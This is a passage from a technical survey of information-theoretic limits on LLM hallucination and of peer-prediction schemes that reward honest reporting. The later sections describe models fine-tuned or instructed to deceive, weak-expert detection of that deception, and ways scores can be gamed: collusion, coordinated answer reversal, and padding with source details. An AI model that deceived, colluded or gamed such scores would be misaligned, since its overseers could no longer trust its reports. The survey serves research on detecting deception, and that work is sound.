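The right-hand side adds up what the model learned about the rules, what it memorized about the atomic facts, and what it retained about which facts appeared in training. The last term doesn't help the model tell true claims from false ones, since an unseen claim may also be true.

If the total is at most C nats and the model accepts all n₁ atomic facts, then in the limit where true atomic claims are rare,

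false acceptance rate ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁).

C_rule, derived from Fano's inequality, is the minimum information needed to identify the rules with a given accuracy. C_gen is the minimum memory of which facts were selected for training, as implied by the gap between the model's performance on training facts and on held-out ones.

Suppose a model has 7 million bits for a million atomic facts. The bound on false acceptances is 0.8% if all the memory goes to those facts, and 1.6% if rules take up a million of those bits. A thousand rules of 100 bits each would raise it only to 0.84%. Rules therefore raise the bound substantially only when they take up a lot of memory in total. The training selection matters even less. With a million training facts and a million held-out ones, a performance gap of 10 percentage points implies a C_gen of only 5,000 nats, or 0.007 bits per atomic fact.

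Xu and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained on three-part statements, such as two people and the relation between them. They set the acceptance threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact, then counted the false atomic claims that reached it. At a fixed model size, more rules led to more false acceptances, while larger models had fewer. Adding inferred facts to the training data didn't always help, since small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate mixture. These results fit the theory, but the experiments didn't measure the three information terms. One badly learned fact can also inflate the count by lowering the threshold.

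### Facts missing from the training data

Models of any size can also hallucinate because a fact never appeared in their training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that if a model is calibrated to the frequencies in the text it learned from, its hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If many facts appeared only once, many others probably didn't appear at all. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of this lower bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough, and that another version avoids this with an extra assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

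Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing writing with classification. Suppose someone draws a string from the training distribution half the time and a random error otherwise. The classifier calls a string valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid strings. Then

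error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability on the strings the classifier accepts and the training distribution's total probability on those strings.

The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepted errors.** If the classifier accepts a fraction a of the errors, the model writes those errors with a total probability of at least a, because each has a probability above 1/|E|.
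- **Rejected valid strings.** If the classifier rejects valid strings with a total training probability of r, the model gives all rejected strings a total probability of at least r − δ. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest goes to errors.

The model's error rate is therefore at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ, and the classifier's error rate is (a + r)/2.

Suppose the birthdays of 20% of people are missing from the data. The classifier can only guess for these people, so a + r is about 0.2. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the model's error rate is at least 19.7% minus δ.

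A model that only repeats birthdays from its training data makes no errors. It avoids the bound because it gives probability 1 to dates that make up only 80% of the true distribution, so δ is 0.2. A model that always writes "I don't know" also avoids the bound, because it writes that sentence far more often than it appears in the training text. The bound therefore depends mainly on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the initial stage of learning to imitate text. Later training can change how often the model abstains. Retrieval can also help by supplying the missing dates, which lowers the classifier's error rate.

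OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a public summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations persist partly because of tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. On such a test, a model that is 10% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains.

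The bound is statistical and contains neither mutual information nor a memory limit. It uses information theory only in assuming that the training data contain no information about the missing facts. But unlike many guarantees in this field, it would rule out some real behaviour, because a model with a small δ can't both lack the facts and avoid errors. A researcher can estimate δ from samples of training text and model output.

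### Contested knowledge

Karpowicz makes a broader argument that some queries force any model to give up at least one desirable property. It treats a model as an auction in which components, such as attention heads, compete to influence the answer. The four properties are:

- **Truthfulness:** each component does best by reporting what it holds.
- **Conservation:** the credits and charges assigned to the components add up to zero.
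- **Participation:** no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

A classical result in auction theory largely fixes the charges once an auction is truthful and optimal. The charges can add up to zero only if a quantity Ω, which in simple cases is the value of the revealed knowledge, splits into parts that each leave out one component. With two components, this requires

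Ω(both reveal) − Ω(only A reveals) − Ω(only B reveals) + Ω(neither reveals) = 0.

If A and B know different facts worth 1 each, the value is 2 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the condition holds (2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0). If they know the same fact, the value with both is only 1, and conservation fails because the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Karpowicz calls such knowledge contested. The current version of the paper describes this as the "corrected" condition for the theorem, and a query that involves two or more relevant facts is no longer enough. With three components, a fact that only two of them share doesn't by itself cause a conflict. There is also no conflict if a possible answer can express the whole relevant truth, or if truthfulness only has to be beneficial on average. The proof does not use participation.

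Conservation, the most important definition, concerns whether quantities balance rather than whether an answer is true. In a version of the theorem for probabilities, it requires the loss of the combined forecast to equal the average loss of its components. This fails whenever the components assign different probabilities to the outcome that occurs. Suppose two equally weighted components give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.40 nats, but the combined forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 nats, so it violates conservation even though it favours the correct answer.

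Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove an answer must be false. Retrieval and tools don't necessarily restore the balance, but a model can still use them to answer correctly. Abstaining may be suboptimal, but it doesn't require the model to assert anything false.

### Truths chosen to defeat a model

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives three arguments that every model without outside help must hallucinate. All three depend on its definition of the truth.

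The diagonalization argument lists all possible models, assigns each a question, and defines the correct answers to that question as everything except the model's most probable output. Each model's most probable answer to its own question is therefore wrong by construction, but this has no bearing on ordinary facts. The guaranteed chance of error is also minute, because the proof shows only that the excluded output has a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. For outputs of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 10⁻⁵⁰. Abstaining does not avoid the error, because if the model's most probable output is "I don't know", the definition makes that answer wrong.

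The uncomputability argument uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Shi and colleagues show that a model which favoured the correct verdict in all but finitely many cases would provide such a procedure, so every model must fail on infinitely many programs. The argument is sound, but only because their definition counts abstention as failure. A model could avoid ever stating a falsehood by running each program for a minute, reporting that it stops if it has done so, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

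In their argument from finite capacity, Shi and colleagues add a question whose correct answer is a long random string. They reason that a model without room for the string must give it almost no probability. But they choose the string after fixing the model, which makes capacity irrelevant. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so a model of any size gives at least one of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. The theorem of Guo and Li doesn't have this weakness, because their model is given the facts before it has to store them.

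Shi and colleagues prove that retrieval offers an "absolute escape". They represent retrieval as an oracle and define the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle is correct by definition. A real search can return a false or irrelevant document, and the model may ignore a good one. Retrieval could supply a particular random string, but no ordinary tool can solve the halting problem.

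### A reliability ceiling from missing context

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses the data-processing limit on a model's output as a share of the uncertainty about the target. Let X be the prompt, Y the target output and Ŷ the model's output. If the model has no access to relevant context missing from the prompt, then

I(Ŷ;Y)/H(Y) ≤ I(X;Y)/H(Y) = R\*.

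Majumdar calls R\* the reliability ceiling. The shortfall, 1 − R\*, has a resolvable part, which retrieval, tools or a better prompt could remove, and a subjective part, which exists because the task has no single right answer.

Reliability here means the share of uncertainty removed, not the share of correct answers. When a prompt lets a model predict a yes-or-no outcome with 80% accuracy, as in the drug-trial table, R\* is only 0.278. This ceiling may also be low because a prompt has several good answers. If a coin toss decides whether the target greeting is "Hello" or "Hi", R\* is zero, although either would do. For programming tasks, Majumdar suggests treating programs that pass the same tests as equivalent.

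As with the earlier data-processing arguments, the model's memory of its training text can break the assumed chain. For example, a user might name a person and ask for their birthday. If we treat the world's facts as fixed, the name determines the date, so R\* is 1 and the theorem rules nothing out. If we treat birthdays as random, the name alone gives no information about the date, so R\* is 0, but a model that had memorized the date would exceed this ceiling.

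Majumdar also argues that reliability falls as outputs get longer, because early errors affect later tokens. One proposition states that if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the chance of an error somewhere in L steps is at least 1 − exp(−εL). A model that never makes errors meets this condition and contradicts the conclusion. The proposition should assume a minimum error rate per step instead of a maximum.

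The ceiling does apply when the information needed to answer is in neither the prompt nor the parameters, such as the result of this morning's blood test. A model could retrieve the result from the patient's record. Without the record, a model that abstains still has low reliability by Majumdar's measure, but it doesn't give the patient a false result.

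## Honest reporting: when paying for mutual information rewards the truth

Mutual information alone can't certify that a model honestly reports the answers it works out. Suppose one model answers balanced yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while a second works out the same answers but reports the opposite of each. Both models' replies have 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits of mutual information with the truth, although only 10% of the second model's replies are correct.

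To tell the two models apart, someone has to settle what their answers mean, for example by fixing an interpretation in advance. Suppose a reader takes each "yes" or "no" to have a 90% probability of being correct. A correct reply then raises the reader's probability for the true answer from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. A wrong reply lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The honest model averages a gain of 0.53 bits per question, and the reversing model averages a loss of 2.0 bits.

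Another way is to use outside information, such as a few questions with known answers. If a tester asks five of these and calls the model honest when at least three replies are correct, the verdict is right 99% of the time for both models. This works only if the model answers the test questions the same way it answers any others.

### Lying as data processing

Peer prediction schemes reward people by comparing their reports with one another, which is useful when nobody can check the answers, as with restaurant reviews. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gave these schemes a common basis in information theory. Each agent receives a private signal, such as an impression of a meal, and submits a report. The scheme pays each agent the mutual information between their report and that of another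 agent picked at random.

Let X be Alice's signal, s(X) her report and Y′ whatever Bob reports. If her report depends only on her signal, then Y′ → X → s(X) is a Markov chain, and

I(s(X);Y′) ≤ I(X;Y′).

Alice cannot raise her payment by lying or guessing, whatever Bob does, because both are ways of processing the signal. Unlike a claim of grounding, this claim needs only an upper limit, which the data-processing inequality provides.

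Suppose Alice and Bob each judge balanced yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and make their errors independently. Their honest reports agree 82% of the time.

| Alice's reports | Bob's reports | Payment to each (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.32 |
| Reverses a random fifth | Honest | 0.11 |
| Always "yes" | Honest | 0 |
| Reverses all | Honest | 0.32 |
| Reverses all | Reverses all | 0.32 |

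The guarantee assumes that each agent applies the same strategy to every question and uses only the private signal. If Alice and Bob instead agree to say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of words, their reports always match and can earn a full bit without either of them thinking about the answer. The guarantee also assumes that the payment equals the true mutual information, which requires knowing how often each combination of signals occurs. Kong and Schoenebeck admit that their scheme is therefore a template for payment rules rather than a rule that can be used as is. Finally, honesty earns strictly more than other strategies only if at least one peer is honest and the signals are distinct enough that blurring them loses information.

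Even then, the guarantee makes an exception for relabelling strategies, such as reversing every answer. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no scheme can avoid this exception without outside knowledge. Suppose 70% of the restaurants in one town are good, and a second town is its mirror image, with 30% good. Honest reviewers in the first town produce the same reports as reviewers in the second who swap "good" and "bad". A scheme that sees only reports has to pay both groups the same. If honesty always paid strictly more than swapping, then

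honest in town 1 > swapped in town 1 = honest in town 2 > swapped in town 2 = honest in town 1,

and a payment would be larger than itself.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky, and point out that it saves no effort. That is a good reply when the reporters are people, who would have to coordinate a swap, but it is weaker when they are copies of one language model, because a single change in training could reverse all their answers at once.

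### The number of questions an exact payment needs

A working scheme must calculate payments from a limited number of reports. For the guarantee to hold exactly, the average payment must equal a measure that obeys the data-processing inequality. Shannon's mutual information can't be used this way because no formula using a fixed number of samples equals it on average.

The squared determinant does qualify. For yes-or-no reports, the determinant is p(yes, yes) × p(no, no) − p(yes, no) × p(no, yes), with Alice's report first in each pair. In the example it is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16, and its square is 0.0256. If Alice reverses a random fifth of her answers, the determinant is multiplied by 0.6, and the payment falls to 36% of what she would get for honest reports. If she reverses all of them, the determinant only changes sign, so its square and the payment stay the same.

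Two questions are enough to estimate the determinant. The score is +1 if both agents say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. It is −1 if Alice says "yes" and Bob "no" to the first, then Alice says "no" and Bob "yes" to the second. In all other cases it is 0. Multiplying the scores from two separate pairs of questions gives a payment whose average is the squared determinant. This payment is very noisy, since in this example only 3% of batches of four questions would give a nonzero payment.

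Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, proved that yes-or-no reports require at least four questions. With three or fewer, the only measure that meets the requirements is zero for every pair of agents. With four or five, only the squared determinant and its multiples meet them, and with six, other measures do too. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extended the result to larger sets of answers. If both agents choose from n answers, a scheme needs 2n questions. If Alice gives one to five stars and Bob answers only "yes" or "no", her expected payment must be zero however many questions the scheme uses.

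For free text, n is the number of possible texts, so no realistic fixed number of questions is enough. Aznag and colleagues found another measure that uses a varying number of questions, fewer than three on average, although a single run may take many more.

### Language models as predictors

Schemes for free text usually settle for approximate payments, using a language model to estimate the probabilities. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for written reviews in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. Their scheme rewards reviewers whose reviews help a language model predict another person's review of the same item. If the predictions are accurate enough, honest and careful reviewing is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can gain much by changing behaviour while the others keep theirs.

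Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to the models themselves. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, predicts each participant's answer with and without seeing another's. Participant s receives

ln p(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln p(Aₜ),

added up over the other participants t and over all the experts. This is the pointwise mutual information between the two answers, as the expert estimates it. The experts earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

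Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same correct beliefs about how often each combination of answers occurs. Honest answers and honest predictions then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher reward. The theorem includes the same claim for experts, but the proof doesn't cover them, and the claim is false. It is also an equilibrium for every participant to always answer "yes", and the experts then earn the highest possible score because they predict every answer perfectly. The error matters only if developers train the experts on their scores, which Qiu and colleagues did not do.

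The second theorem drops the shared beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. Participants and experts instead draw their beliefs independently from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, honesty is an equilibrium up to a possible gain of ε from deviating, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how much two agents' beliefs can differ. For a four-option question where nobody gives any option a probability below 1%, I₀ and L₀ can each be about 4.6. With ε = 0.1 nats and δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, that number would be about 7 million even with the same constants. The main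 experiments used a few participants and often a single expert, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The scores also depend on how the expert reads the answers. Suppose the expert in the Alice and Bob example always expects Bob to agree with Alice 82% of the time. If Alice alone reverses her answers, her average score falls from 0.32 bits to −1.08, so this fixed expectation does penalize a lone liar. If Bob reverses his answers too, their reports again agree 82% of the time, and both score 0.32.

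### Tests with small experts

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

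The answers in those pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the deceptive model learned from a population with an honest majority. The result is useful to a developer who has such a population, but the experiment didn't test whether models trained together would become honest.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal which participants have instructions to deceive. The model judge became worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than 100 times. Peer prediction also outperformed the judge against a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

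In a more detailed test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions:

| Expert | Share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

The smallest experts did well, but the theorems about mutual information can't explain why. By Bayes' rule, p(B|A)/p(B) equals p(A|B)/p(A), so an expert with consistent probabilities would give the two copies the same score on every question. (Like the proofs, this ignores any reward for predicting one's own answer.) The honest copy's advantage must come from inconsistencies in the probabilities the expert assigns to honest and deceptive text. The test is still good evidence that the score can detect this kind of deception.

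Qiu and colleagues compare a weak expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and has to rely on an informant, so a misleading informant does more damage to the juror's predictions. Deception may also hurt a weak expert more because of the three earlier questions the expert saw, along with both participants' answers. A stronger expert might learn from these how to decode a deceptive participant, while a weak one would keep reading the answers literally.

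Detecting deception is also easier than detecting errors. The correlation between the score and answer correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject area, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

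### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace Shannon's measure with the total variation distance between real pairs of responses and shuffled ones. A language model, the critic, sees two responses and decides whether they describe the same source. The score is

(share of real pairs accepted) + (share of shuffled pairs rejected) − 1.

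A critic that accepts 80% of real pairs and rejects 70% of shuffled ones gets a score of 0.5. With fixed decision rules, this score is a lower bound on the true distance, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.02. The true distance obeys the data-processing inequality and never exceeds 1. Robertson and Koyejo extended McAllester and Stratos's theorem to show that the severe limit on certifying Shannon information doesn't apply to this measure.

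This measure is easier to estimate, but it reaches its maximum quickly. As with the contrastive bound, a false summary that names the right drug can get the top score.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on translation, summarization and peer review, with about 30 kinds of response in each of ten datasets. Some were faithful, some changed only the style, and others distorted the content or were low-effort. The score separated responses that preserved information from those that didn't by more than half a standard deviation in all ten datasets. When the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was asked which response was better, its judgments achieved this separation in only four datasets, or nine when it could also see the source.

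In nine datasets, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one problematic response 70–77% of the time. In peer review, the figure was only 54%, and reviews with falsified results scored about the same as faithful reviews (0.89 and 0.90). On news articles, summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, close to the 0.64 for summaries written by people. The judge did much worse on these even with the article, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23.

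The researchers also tried to manipulate the score on summaries of Reddit posts by changing letter case, changing the format, adding padding or inserting short codes. The share of correctly ordered pairs stayed between 71% and 76%, compared with 54–67% for the judge that saw the source. But changing letter case raised the average score by 0.07. By the data-processing inequality, such a change can't raise the true distance, so the increase came from the critic.

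A follow-up by Robertson (2025), *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, found that the rankings were fairly stable. A third of the comparisons was enough to reproduce the ranking almost exactly, and the rankings from two different critics had a correlation of 0.87.

Robertson and Koyejo did not test an agent that adds as many source details as it can to increase its overlap with other responses. They note that their theory doesn't cover this strategy, because the agent draws on the source again instead of processing an existing response. Such an agent could raise its score while writing a worse summary.

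### Which equilibrium training reaches

Models may not learn to be honest even when honesty is an equilibrium. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied agents that adjust their behaviour over a series of questions. A common standard for such learning is "no regret", meaning that in hindsight no single fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more on average. They proved that meeting this standard does not guarantee honesty, because under any scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can follow a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores their signals and still have no regret.

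Feng and colleagues also have a positive result for yes-or-no questions, under a scheme that pays Alice 1 for matching Bob's answer to the same question and charges her 1 for matching his answer to the previous one. Honest reporting earns an average of 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 in the example. If both agents choose strategies by their accumulated rewards, and the learning rule meets a further condition, they end up either both reporting honestly or both reversing every answer. Feng and colleagues count both outcomes as truthful, because no one can tell them apart from the reports alone.

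They suggest that one extra bit, which of the two signals is more common, could tell the outcomes apart. In the restaurant example, if most restaurants are known to be good, the scheme can recognise a town where most reports are "bad". When a question's two answers are equally common, the extra bit has to come from elsewhere, such as a question with a known answer.

The starting point probably matters too. In the proof, agents that have earned more from honesty are more likely to choose it again. A language model begins with the ordinary meanings of words, which should favour honesty over reversal. But the same reinforcement would help preserve deception in a group that was already deceptive.

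### Shared errors and shared shortcuts

Peer prediction can also reward models for making the same mistakes. Suppose two models are right on only 60% of balanced yes-or-no questions but always agree, and say "yes" half the time. Their mutual information is 1 bit, more than three times what Alice and Bob earn with 90% accuracy and independent errors. Models that learned from much the same text are likely to share some misconceptions.

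In a group of two honest and two deceptive participants, each earns the sum of its mutual information with the other three. If every honest participant shares the same amount of information with every deceptive one, the honest two rank higher only when they share more information with each other than the deceptive two do.

Qiu and colleagues observed this kind of failure with Mistral-7B as the expert. When one of the four participants was deceptive, it scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants generally kept their advantage, though results were mixed with three deceivers. Small experts again did better than large ones in a test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families. So the method doesn't always need an honest majority, but Qiu and colleagues leave protection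 against collusion as an open problem.

Models can also agree on something true but trivial. Lu and colleagues cite work on peer grading in which all the graders rely on a low-effort shortcut, and no other equilibrium would make one grader better off without making another worse off. Their remedy is to reward a review only for what it adds to a synopsis of the item, such as a paper's abstract. They replace I(X;Y) with I(X;Y|Z), where Z is the synopsis. On reviews of conference papers, the new score penalized AI-written reviews more than the original did. The remedy works for shortcuts that someone can write down in advance, but a misconception that nobody has noticed won't be in the synopsis.

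*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model's response X and a peer's response Y are independent once the task W is known. The data-processing inequality then gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;W), so the information the responses share is a lower bound on how much information X carries about the task. A claim of grounding needs such a bound, and it holds even if the peer's response is incorrect. But two models that misread every document in the same way also satisfy the assumption, so their responses can carry a lot of information about the task and still be wrong.

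### Honest belief and truth

In all these theorems, honesty means reporting one's own signal, whether or not that signal is correct. If a model's signal for the capital of Australia is "Sydney", the payment gives it no incentive to report "Canberra".

It is also unclear what a language model's private signal is. The theory assumes that the agent has an answer before deciding what to report. For a model instructed to deceive, the answer it would give without those instructions is a reasonable candidate. A model fine-tuned on deceptive answers may have no separate honest answer left. In reply, Robertson and Koyejo cite evidence that simple probes can separate true statements from false ones in models' hidden states. This suggests that a model can represent the truth while writing something false, but it doesn't show that the model has a definite answer to every question.

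Known answers can help with all of these problems, even if they cover only a few questions. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several possible experts on a small set of tasks with correct labels and using the one that performs best.
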